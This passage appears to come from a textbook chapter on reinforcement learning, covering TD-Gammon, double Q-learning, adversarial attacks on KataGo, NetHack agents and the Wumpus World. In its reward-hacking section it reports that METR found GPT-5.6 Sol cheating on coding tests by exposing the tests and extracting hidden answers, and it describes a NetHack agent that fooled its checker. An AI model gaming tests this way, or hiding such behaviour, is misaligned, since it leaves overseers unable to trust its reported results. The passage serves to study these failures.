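Backgammon suits the method especially well. Two players roll dice and race their checkers around the board in opposite directions. Landing on an opponent's lone checker sends it back to the start, and a row of occupied points can hold the opponent up. The first player to take all their checkers off wins the stake, or twice the stake (a "gammon") if the opponent has not taken any off. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains why the usual ways of programming a game fail here. There are more than 10²⁰ positions, which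 is too many to store in a table. Each turn has about 400 continuations (21 different rolls with about 20 legal moves each), compared with 30 to 40 in chess, so a program can't search far ahead. A programmer can instead work with experts to write rules for judging positions, but this takes a long time and copies the experts' mistakes. Over the previous twenty years, backgammon players had dropped many beliefs that nearly all experts once shared.

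A program can learn the value of a position without an expert, and the learned value accounts for the chance in dice rolls. If a position leads to a win in six games out of ten, its value settles near 0.6 without anybody listing the rolls that decide the game. The estimates can keep improving as the program plays more games.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro wrote the backgammon program TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. Its core is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The inputs, which in the first experiments were just the numbers of White and Black checkers at each location, feed a layer of "hidden" nodes (40 in the best of these early networks). Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The hidden nodes feed four outputs in the same way, and these estimate each side's chances of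 winning normally and of winning a gammon.

Suppose the four estimates for a position are 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10. A gammon counts double, so White's expected score, which players call the equity, is 0.45 + 2 × 0.15 − 0.30 − 2 × 0.10 = +0.25 points. This is the expected-utility formula again, with utilities from the rules of the game and probabilities from the network.

To choose a move, the program lists every legal move for the roll, calculates the equity of each resulting position, and plays the move that gives its side the best equity. The program can work out where each move leads, so it needs a value only for each position, whereas Q-learning needs one for each state-action pair.

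The network learns by temporal-difference learning, the family of methods to which Q-learning also belongs. An estimate made one move later is usually slightly better informed, so the program shifts earlier estimates towards later ones. After move t it changes the weights w as follows:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the network's estimate for the position at time t, so the bracket contains the change in the estimate from one position to the next. The sum runs over all positions k from the start of the game up to t. The gradient ∇Yₖ measures how each weight affects the estimate for position k. The step size α is small, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the latest change in the estimate corrects the estimates for much earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

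A short example shows what λ does. To keep it simple, suppose that each position has its own entry in a table instead of sharing a network's weights, and that α is 0.1. White's estimated chance of winning is 0.50, then 0.60, then 0.40, and then White wins, which counts as 1. The successive changes are +0.10, −0.20 and +0.60. If we ignore the small corrections made along the way, the estimate for the opening position changes by:

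- λ = 0: 0.1 × 0.10 = +0.010
- λ = 0.7: 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.49 × 0.60) = +0.025
- λ = 1: 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.20 + 0.60) = +0.050

The opening estimate moves towards the next estimate if λ = 0, and towards the final result if λ = 1, because the estimates in between then cancel out.

TD-Gammon started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. Its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, while a normal game between people lasts 50 to 60. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit lone enemy checkers and protect its own, and after several tens of thousands it had learned more sophisticated ideas. After 200,000 games the network with raw inputs played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and had won a computer tournament in 1989.

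Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made inputs, which encoded expert concepts such as the strength of a blockade. The resulting program was TD-Gammon 1.0. Version 2.0 had much more training and also looked ahead to the opponent's replies. For version 2.1, a blog post titled *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon* gives a total of 1.5 million training games. The three versions played these matches against leading players:

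| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | Top players at the 1992 World Cup | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Most commercial programs of the time lost well over a point per game at this level. Players can double the stakes during a game, so one game can be worth several points. This makes 40 or 50 games too few to reliably measure differences as small as those between the three versions. The experts' study of individual moves is better evidence. Kit Woolsey, then among the world's top players, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games and concluded that it judged positions far better than he did.

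TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had moved one checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, which risks a hit. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two checkers furthest back higher. A rollout, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice, supported the split. The rollout was TD-Gammon's own, so it was not an independent check, but players who tried the split then won tournaments with it, and the old move almost disappeared.

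The program still depended partly on experts. Without the hand-made inputs, it only equalled Neurogammon, and it decided when to double the stakes by putting its estimates into a formula from the 1970s. Woolsey also found that in technical positions, where a player can calculate the right move, it was weaker than people.

Backgammon's dice also helped TD-Gammon learn. The program did no deliberate exploration, even in training, but the dice kept leading it to new positions. They also ensured that even random play eventually finished the game and produced a result to learn from. Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, a program training against itself might see only a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that works when it plays itself. He noted that this had happened in checkers and Go.

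### Deep Q-networks and AlphaZero

TD-Gammon needed a programmer to encode the board and the legal moves. The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind researchers published in 2015, learned to play Atari video games from the screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes its design. DQN is a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image. It takes the last four frames as input and outputs a Q value for every action. Training on one game took 200 million frames, or about a week on one graphics processor.

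Two additions made Q-learning work much better with a large network. DQN stores past experiences and trains on a random sample of them, so it doesn't learn only from the last few seconds of play. It also keeps an older copy of the network, called the target network, and uses it to calculate the value of the next state. The copy stays fixed for many steps, so the value the network learns to match doesn't shift with every update. Using the same settings for every game, DQN reached human level on many of them.

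AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it added search to the learned values. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, explain the method as KataGo, an open-source Go program, uses it. The network has two kinds of output, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program then searches:

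1. From the current position it follows moves that it has already considered, favouring those with good estimates and those that it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates its value.
3. The program updates the average value of every move on the way there. One such pass is a visit.
4. After a set number of visits, it chooses a move according to how the search has turned out.

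In training, the program adjusts the network's move probabilities to match the results of the search and its value estimate to match the result of the game. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so each round of training gives the network better moves to learn from. The search needs the rules of the game to determine which position each move produces.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

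An agent that chooses the action with the highest of several uncertain value estimates will usually overestimate that action's value. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With two actions, the higher estimate averages 0.56. Buyers at auctions know this effect as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

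Q-learning has this problem at every step because its update uses the highest estimate in the next state. In the example, the update would add about 1.54γ to the value of an action that leads to a state worth nothing, and later updates would pass the error back to earlier states. In practice the errors differ between states, so they can change which action looks best. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the right actions.

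The highest estimate can be too high even without random noise. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved that if m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero but have a mean square of C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). For ten actions and C = 1, the excess is at least one third.

*Double Q-learning*, a 2010 paper by van Hasselt, illustrates the damage with a game of roulette. The player can make any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which neither wins nor loses money. Walking away is the best choice. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, with a step size inversely proportional to the number of updates, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. An agent acting on those estimates would never stop betting. A step size that shrank more slowly brought the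 values down to about $9.60, which is still far too high.

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables of values, A and B. After each experience the program picks one of them at random to correct. If it picks A, it finds the action a* that has the highest value in A in the new state, but takes the value of that action from B:

A(s,a) ← A(s,a) + α [ r + γ B(s′,a*) − A(s,a) ]

The update for B swaps the roles of the two tables. If an action looks best in A because of a lucky error, B is unlikely to contain the same error, since it was updated from different experiences. For the ten worthless actions, the value taken from the second table averages 0, which is their true value. In the roulette example, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than ordinary Q-learning.

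Double Q-learning can make estimates too low. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, again with independent errors of standard deviation 1. Taking the higher estimate yields 1.20 on average, which is 0.20 too high. With two tables, choosing by table A gives the wrong action about 24% of the time, so the value from table B averages 0.76, which is 0.24 too low. Double Q-learning is therefore slightly less accurate here, and it helps most when many actions have similar values. Van Hasselt also proved that with a table of values, and enough visits to every state and action, its estimates still reach the correct values in the end.

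For Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea in Double DQN, which uses the current network to choose an action and DQN's older copy of the network to estimate that action's value. Ordinary DQN's estimates ended up well above the rewards its finished policies collected. In two games the excess was extreme, and scores fell when the overestimates began. Double DQN's estimates were more accurate, and it scored much higher on several games. But *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still calls overestimation "pervasive" in reinforcement learning.

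TD-Gammon succeeded even though its equity estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and good play often depends on much smaller differences. The positions it compared on any one turn were very similar, because each was one move away from the current one, so the network misjudged them by similar amounts. An error shared by all the candidates doesn't change their order, and picking the highest estimate adds no upward bias.

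### Go positions that KataGo misjudges

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo plays Go far better than any human, but Wang and colleagues trained programs that beat it by steering it into positions it misjudges.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes a program trained to beat the Go program KataGo. Its training differs from AlphaZero's mainly in that the attacking program plays against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learns only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can run that network on any position but cannot read the weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full KataGo, so it starts against an early, weaker version and moves on to stronger ones as it begins to win.

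The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The team then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the outcome. With this rule in place, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

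A second attacker, trained against the version with this rule, found a weakness that was harder to fix. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but its estimated probability of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

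The attacker plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. People can also copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

Researchers only partly understand why a ring of stones misleads KataGo. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that its convolutional network evaluates a group's safety by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It had the same weakness, so the convolutional design cannot be the whole explanation. They consider training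 by self-play a likely cause. Both players share the weakness, so neither exploits it and the network is rarely trained on the resulting positions, much as Tesauro had warned. More search makes the program somewhat more likely to find the capture but doesn't remove the weakness.

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included some games that start from ring positions, initially 0.08% of all games. This was enough to stop the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it began to win again. Tseng and colleagues also tried a stronger form of the defence, alternating between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The table shows how new attackers fared against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same experiments.

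| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The defences did make attacks take more computation. One new attacker, with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack took little computation, but the defender did not learn a general principle that also covered the next variant. In the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu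 remarked that this attack and the one on the transformer were still attacks on rings. An amateur who learns to watch for rings can deal with all of them. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024.

Another attack, which doesn't involve rings, gets KataGo to give away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo's code includes this rule, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves it forbids. A logic-based agent applies a rule wherever its conditions hold, but KataGo's network has to learn from examples how the marked moves affect the value of a position, and in this case it hadn't learned enough.

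### Rewards that differ from the goal

A program with accurate estimates can also do the wrong thing if its reward doesn't match what its designers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. A player is supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

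This is reward hacking, since the agent earned a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. A better learning algorithm would not have helped, because going in circles earned more points. Google DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards make a task easier to learn, but they can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

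If γ is 1 and the potential is the boat's distance along the course, moving forward ten metres earns 10 and moving back ten metres loses 10. A full circle earns zero, so the boat gains nothing by staying in the lagoon. This works because the designer can measure progress along a race course, but many tasks have no such measure.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* examines how far a designer can rely on a substitute reward. It calls two rewards unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on one never lowers the score on the other. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, then two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and an agent can't learn anything from a constant reward. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the agent is limited to a finite set of policies.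 The result is about which policies exist, so it doesn't imply that a given agent will find a harmful one.

An evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, shows that test scores raise the same difficulty. In June 2026 it measured the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

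METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

- as failures, which is its usual practice: about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40
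- left out altogether: 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400
- as successes: more than 270 hours

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts removes all data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the highest figure is far beyond the range in which the test is reliable. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

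In CoastRunners, the agent's training reward was the game score. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol after training, so its test doesn't show which reward, if any, led the model to cheat. But the designers' problem is similar, because an automatic check for correct answers also accepts answers obtained by cheating. METR found it mildly reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less visibly, since that model might only have learned to hide it.

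### The reward hypothesis

Both cases leave open whether a correct reward always exists. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that it does. On this view, any goal or purpose can be well understood as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of three assumptions that have shaped the field, and urge researchers to treat it with more care. (They concede that "dogma" is a harsh word for something that its originator called a hypothesis.)

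A large reward for finishing and a small penalty for each second would have expressed the goal in CoastRunners well enough, but OpenAI used a different reward, so the boat is not a counterexample. The serious objections concern goals that no reward can express. In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues treated a goal as a set of preferences over outcomes. They showed that a reward can rank agents in the same order as those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, called γ-temporal indifference. The fifth requires, roughly, that putting the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by the discount factor.

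Abel and colleagues question completeness because there may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or even for a walk on the beach and breakfast, which is also why the monk's life and the libertine's were hard to rank. They question independence using the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Writing U for utility, the first preference requires 0.11 U(1 million) to be greater than 0.10 U(5 million) + 0.01 U(0). The second requires it to be smaller. No utilities satisfy both, so no reward can reproduce this attitude to risk. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that these preferences are a mistake that nobody should build into a machine. That reply is reasonable for small,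 repeated gambles, but less convincing when a designer wants to give special weight to avoiding a rare disaster.

Abel and colleagues would keep rewards, but they want researchers to know what they give up when they express a goal as a reward, and to consider other ways of stating goals, including measures of risk, constraints and formulas in logic. For instance, the designer of a racing boat could keep a reward for speed and add a separate logical condition that the boat must pass the markers in order.

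## Hand-written rules against trained networks in NetHack and the Wumpus World

Backgammon and Go players can see the whole board, and their games end within a few hundred moves. NetHack, a text-based computer game from 1987, hides more from the player and can last far longer. The player must go down through about 50 dungeon levels, find the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back to the surface. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which turned the game into a test for learning programs, counts over 450 items and 580 types of monster. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise a route. It shows only the current level, and the player often has to test an object to find out what it does. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and death is permanent. The game is hard for people too. According to a revised version of *diff History for Neural Language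 Agents* (2023), only about 0.96% of the games on one public server in January 2024 ended in a win.

NetHack's source code is public, so a programmer can look up exactly how much damage a monster does, but nobody can write down in advance what the next level will contain.

### The 2021 challenge

In 2021 Facebook AI Research, the competition platform AIcrowd and several universities held a NetHack contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They allowed any method and offered separate prizes for programs with and without a neural network. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports 483 registered entrants and 631 submissions over 144 days. In the final round each submission played 4,096 games. The character's role changed from game to game, which mattered a great deal because a Valkyrie starts as a much better fighter than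 a Tourist. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median game score.

No program won a game, so the median score decided the ranking. Hand-written programs took the top three places. The best of them, AutoAscend, had a median of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry with a neural network. The highest score by a hand-written program in any single game was about five times the highest by an entry with a neural network.

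Even RAPH, the winner of the neural prize, was a hybrid in which a hand-written list of priorities chose among skills such as eating and exploring, and a trained network took over when a monster came near. KakaoBrain, which the organisers present as the best purely neural entry, learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, though with a hand-designed set of actions and extra rewards for certain roles. Most of the learned entries adjusted the probabilities of actions directly and used value estimates only to guide training, so they were less closely related to Q-learning than the Atari players were.

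Game score is a poor measure of progress towards winning. The lowest possible score for a win is 12,200, and human wins average 6.98 million. Many teams raised their median score by "camping", staying on the first levels and killing weak monsters. This protects a Tourist, but the character runs out of food and never reaches the amulet. No program won in over half a million evaluation games, according to the organisers' website, NetHack Challenge. Both winning symbolic teams had intended to enter the neural track but switched because their hand-written methods scaled much better. It is therefore hard to explain the result by assuming that the rule-writers didn't know machine learning.

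### How AutoAscend chooses an action

AutoAscend keeps a record of every level it has visited, including where the stairs lead, what the shops sell and how old each corpse is. Its behaviour comes from a set of strategies. On the code page *AutoAscend*, a strategy consists of a condition for starting it and the behaviour that follows. If a monster appears while the program is exploring, the combat strategy interrupts exploration. If the character is then badly hurt, emergency healing interrupts combat. The rules for eating are typical:

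1. Eat fresh, safe corpses from the ground until the character is full.
2. If there are none and the character is hungry, eat rations from the pack.
3. As a last resort, pray when the character is fainting, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

The third rule applies only once the character is already fainting, and 32% of AutoAscend's games ended while the character was unconscious from hunger.

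AutoAscend follows hand-written rules but does not prove theorems. A programmer decided that it should fight monsters, and the program only checks whether one is present. It comes closest to deduction when it identifies items. Each kind of item has one appearance per game, so once the program has identified a kind, it can rule that kind out for every other appearance. The contest therefore compared explicit rules with learned behaviour but hardly tested deduction.

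In a fight, AutoAscend doesn't follow a simple rule but scores each option by a hand-written formula and takes the one with the highest value. It has 34 options: moving, striking, shooting or zapping a wand in each of eight directions, waiting, and writing "Elbereth", a word that scares off some monsters. The team suggested that a learned formula might do better.

### Networks trained on AutoAscend's games

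Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, tested whether a network could learn to play by copying hand-written rules that already play well. They modified AutoAscend to record which strategy produced each keystroke, and collected 109,907 games with about 3.2 billion steps. They then trained networks to predict AutoAscend's next keystroke from the screen. This method, called behavioural cloning, needs no reward.

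Their starting point was the network of the team Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 (no relation to OpenAI's later model), which had come third in the neural track. It is an LSTM, a network that carries a summary of the past from step to step. Piterbarg and colleagues tried three changes:

- Strategy labels: the network first predicts AutoAscend's current strategy, and a part specialised for that strategy then picks the key.
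- A transformer on top of the LSTM, which can look directly at the last 64 steps.
- Reinforcement learning alongside the copying, so that the network also learns from its own games.

Each network trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor. The last column of the table shows what share of the original 7,898-point gap in mean score each version closed.

| Version | Mean score | Median score | Gap closed |
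|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, LSTM | 658 | 403 | – |
| Copying, LSTM with strategy labels | 931 | 614 | 3.5% |
| Copying, LSTM and transformer | 1,318 | 914 | 8.4% |
| Copying, LSTM and transformer with labels | 1,151 | 731 | 6.2% |
| Copying and reinforcement learning, LSTM | 1,204 | 779 | 6.9% |
| Copying and reinforcement learning, LSTM with labels | 1,551 | 972 | 11.3% |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 4,918 | 100% |

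The best version closed about a ninth of the gap. The gains from separate improvements also don't simply add together. The labels helped the plain LSTM, which was too weak to fit the data, but they made the transformer version worse when it was trained only by copying. Doubling the size of the transformer network lowered its score. Training on more games helped less and less, and the mean score levelled off at around 1,000 as the number of games approached 100,000.

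Piterbarg and colleagues wanted results that would apply beyond NetHack, so they left out hand-built aids of the kind RAPH and KakaoBrain had used. Their best median is therefore below RAPH's. This choice may also be why they describe AutoAscend's lead in the contest as "over four times" when the organisers report nearly three times.

### Later learners and language-model agents

At the end of 2024, *Syllabus* described reinforcement learning in NetHack as behind both hand-written programs and imitation learning. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents on 30 billion frames of the game. These agents learned on two levels, choosing a longer-lasting behaviour first and individual actions second. They clearly beat agents without the upper level, and their results improved with scale.

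One apparent breakthrough in NetHack was partly reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress in the game. The agent had an unprecedented 40% success rate at finding the Oracle, a character some levels down. It had learned to take a hallucinogen, which makes monsters look like other creatures, and the environment checked only whether something that looked like the Oracle was next to the agent.

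More recent agents use a language model to read a description of the screen and choose what to do. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, gave 14 such models either single keystrokes, 78 hand-written skills such as "explore", or both. They report game score, the deepest level reached, and "progression", a percentage from the benchmark *BALROG* (2024). Progression depends on the highest dungeon and experience levels reached, scaled by records of human games. The averages over the 14 models were:

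| Measure | Keystrokes | Skills | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.98% | 1.88% |
| Game score | 84 | 318 | 291 |
| Deepest level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.79 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $0.59 | $1.36 |

The skills are cheaper because ordinary code carries out most of the steps, so the agent calls the language model about a fifth as often. Keystrokes are still useful when no skill can do what the agent needs. In one game, a guard in a vault told GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, to drop its gold, and no skill could do that. After several failed attempts, GPT-5 typed the individual keys to drop the gold and followed the corridor out. AutoAscend also gets out of vaults, but only because its programmers foresaw the situation and wrote a rule for it.

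Cupiał and colleagues also trained two small models to use the skills. The better one, Qwen-3.5-4B, first learned to copy a larger model's games and then trained by reinforcement learning, with the change in game score as its reward. It reached a mean score of 1,016, a progression of 5.25% and an average depth of 5.86 levels. In Piterbarg and colleagues' tests, AutoAscend scored over eight times as much but reached only level 3.1 on average. The two studies used different game settings, so these figures can't rank the programs. They do show how far score and depth can diverge when programmers are competing for score, as AutoAscend's were. None of Cupiał and colleagues' agents came close to winning. GPT-5 was already a year old by then, however, and newer models may do better.

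### A test with actual deduction

The Wumpus World is a textbook puzzle in which a logic-based agent derives its moves. The standard version is a grid of 16 squares with three pits, a monster called the Wumpus, and a bar of gold. The agent feels a breeze next to a pit and smells a stench next to the Wumpus. It must find the gold and leave from its starting square. It has one arrow that can kill the Wumpus.

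Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, compared a first-order-logic agent written in Prolog with three deep Q-networks. The logical agent marks each hazard on each square as unknown, possible, true or false. Suppose it starts at (1,1) and feels no breeze. It can then conclude that (1,2) and (2,1) contain no pit. At (1,2) it feels a breeze and marks (1,3) and (2,2) as possible pits. It then tries (2,1), feels no breeze, and concludes that (2,2) has no pit. Only a pit at (1,3) can now explain the earlier breeze, so the agent marks that pit as true.

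It then goes through its rules in order and acts on the first that applies. It climbs out if it is at the entrance with the gold, picks up the gold if it sees a glitter, and shoots if it is certain that the Wumpus is ahead. Otherwise it prefers safe new squares, then squares it has already visited, then risky ones.

The first network received −1,000 for dying, +1,000 for leaving with the gold, and smaller rewards for steps such as visiting a new square. For the second, the team cut the penalty for death to 100 and raised the reward for winning to 10,000. The third had the same rewards plus maps of where it had met breezes, stenches and walls. All four agents played the same 10,000 random games, 1.87% of which were impossible to win.

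| Agent | Games won | Games survived | Average steps in a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 31.5% | 71.7% | 12.9 |
| Second network, new rewards | 38.0% | 79.0% | 14.0 |
| Third network, new rewards and maps | 45.2% | 85.2% | 15.4 |
| Logical agent | 50.8% | 100% | 22.9 |

The logical agent never died, but it failed to win 49% of games. When it could not prove any new square safe, it walked around the squares it already knew until the game stopped it after 100 steps. Its rule for risky moves applies only when there is no square to revisit, which almost never happens. If only winning counts, putting revisits first is a mistake, because a stuck agent loses nothing by taking a chance. If dying is worse than failing to win, the right move depends on the probability of a pit, which the label "possible" does not give.

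The difference grew with grid size. When the grid went from 16 squares to 49, the logical agent's win rate rose from 50% to 64%, while the win rate of the network with maps fell from 44% to 15%. Larger grids probably leave more ways around the hazards, since the share of impossible games also fell almost to zero. The logical agent can use these routes because its rules apply to any square. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the logical agent keeps track of which way it is facing, and the paper does not list this among the networks' inputs. A network without this information can't tell where a step forward will lead.

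Pawlicki and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the networks had learned rules like the logical agent's. They recorded what each agent perceived and did, then trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, to predict its actions. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, such as "if there is a breeze and a glitter, grab". The logical agent's tree yielded nine rules, and the networks' trees yielded 12 or 13 each. Two rules counted as a match if they shared at least 60% of their combined conditions. By this measure, four rules from the first network, five from the second and seven from the third matched the logical agent's.

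These matches are weak evidence of similar reasoning. The trees predicted the right action only about 70% of the time, and the measure, as the paper defines it, compares the rules' conditions but ignores their actions. For example, one rule extracted from the logical agent makes the agent turn if it is at the entrance without the gold and has felt neither a breeze nor a bump. A rule extracted from the second network has the same conditions except for the bump, but makes the agent move forward. The two rules count as a match because they share three of four conditions. The logical agent's real rules are known, so they also provide a check on the method. They include one for shooting the Wumpus, but the extracted rules do not.

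### Explanations for the gap

The organisers of the NetHack challenge attributed the hand-written programs' lead largely to how easily programmers could build in strategies and facts. AutoAscend, for example, calculates damage with formulas from the game's own code, whereas a network has to learn from experience which monsters are dangerous. Cupiał and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation most directly, because they kept the models the same and added only hand-written skills. Progression nearly tripled, and in reinforcement learning with the same number of updates, the average gain in dungeon level was 7.2 times as large. But the knowledge apparently has to be in a form the agent can use. Large language models were almost certainly trained on a good deal of text about NetHack, yet they hardly got beyond the first level when they played by choosing single keystrokes.

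Sparse reward only partly explains the networks' low scores. An agent that learns from scratch has trouble working out which of thousands of earlier steps led to a good result. But Piterbarg and colleagues' copying networks learned without any reward, from a teacher that showed them what to do at every step, and the best of them still reached only 15% of the teacher's mean score. Copying is also difficult because a small mistake can lead to situations in which the teacher never showed how to recover. Adding reinforcement learning to the copying helped most of the networks, but they still scored far below the teacher.

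Memory affects performance in both games. AutoAscend can look up a staircase it passed thousands of steps ago. The transformer has direct access to only 64 steps, while half of AutoAscend's recorded games lasted over 27,000. Removing the LSTM's longer memory made the network much worse. In the Wumpus World, maps raised the network's win rate by seven percentage points. But a programmer chose what those maps recorded, so part of that gain again comes from built-in knowledge.

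How much computing power matters is harder to settle. Two days on one graphics processor is little computation, but KakaoBrain trained each of its policies for 10 billion steps with 16 processors and still finished far behind AutoAscend. Piterbarg and colleagues found that their networks' scores levelled off within the time allowed, and concluded that more data and larger networks would not be enough. But those networks were trained to copy AutoAscend, while Henaff and colleagues' agents, which learned from their own play, were still improving with scale at 30 billion frames.

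## Planning problems given to language models and to a symbolic planner

AutoAscend's programmers could build facts about NetHack into their program, while the networks had to learn them from examples or from play. A formal planning task removes this difference by giving every system the same complete description of the actions and their effects. This makes it fairer to compare a symbolic planner with a language model, which has learned from text and usually also from rewards.

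### A block-stacking task in PDDL

Researchers usually write planning tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from a 1998 competition that Drew McDermott, the critic of the logical programme, helped to set up. A domain file defines the possible relations and actions, and a task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses PDDL for classical planning, in which there is one agent, actions always have their specified effects, and the agent knows the whole state.

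In Blocksworld, the most familiar domain, a hand moves one block at a time. Lifting block x off block y looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
    (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

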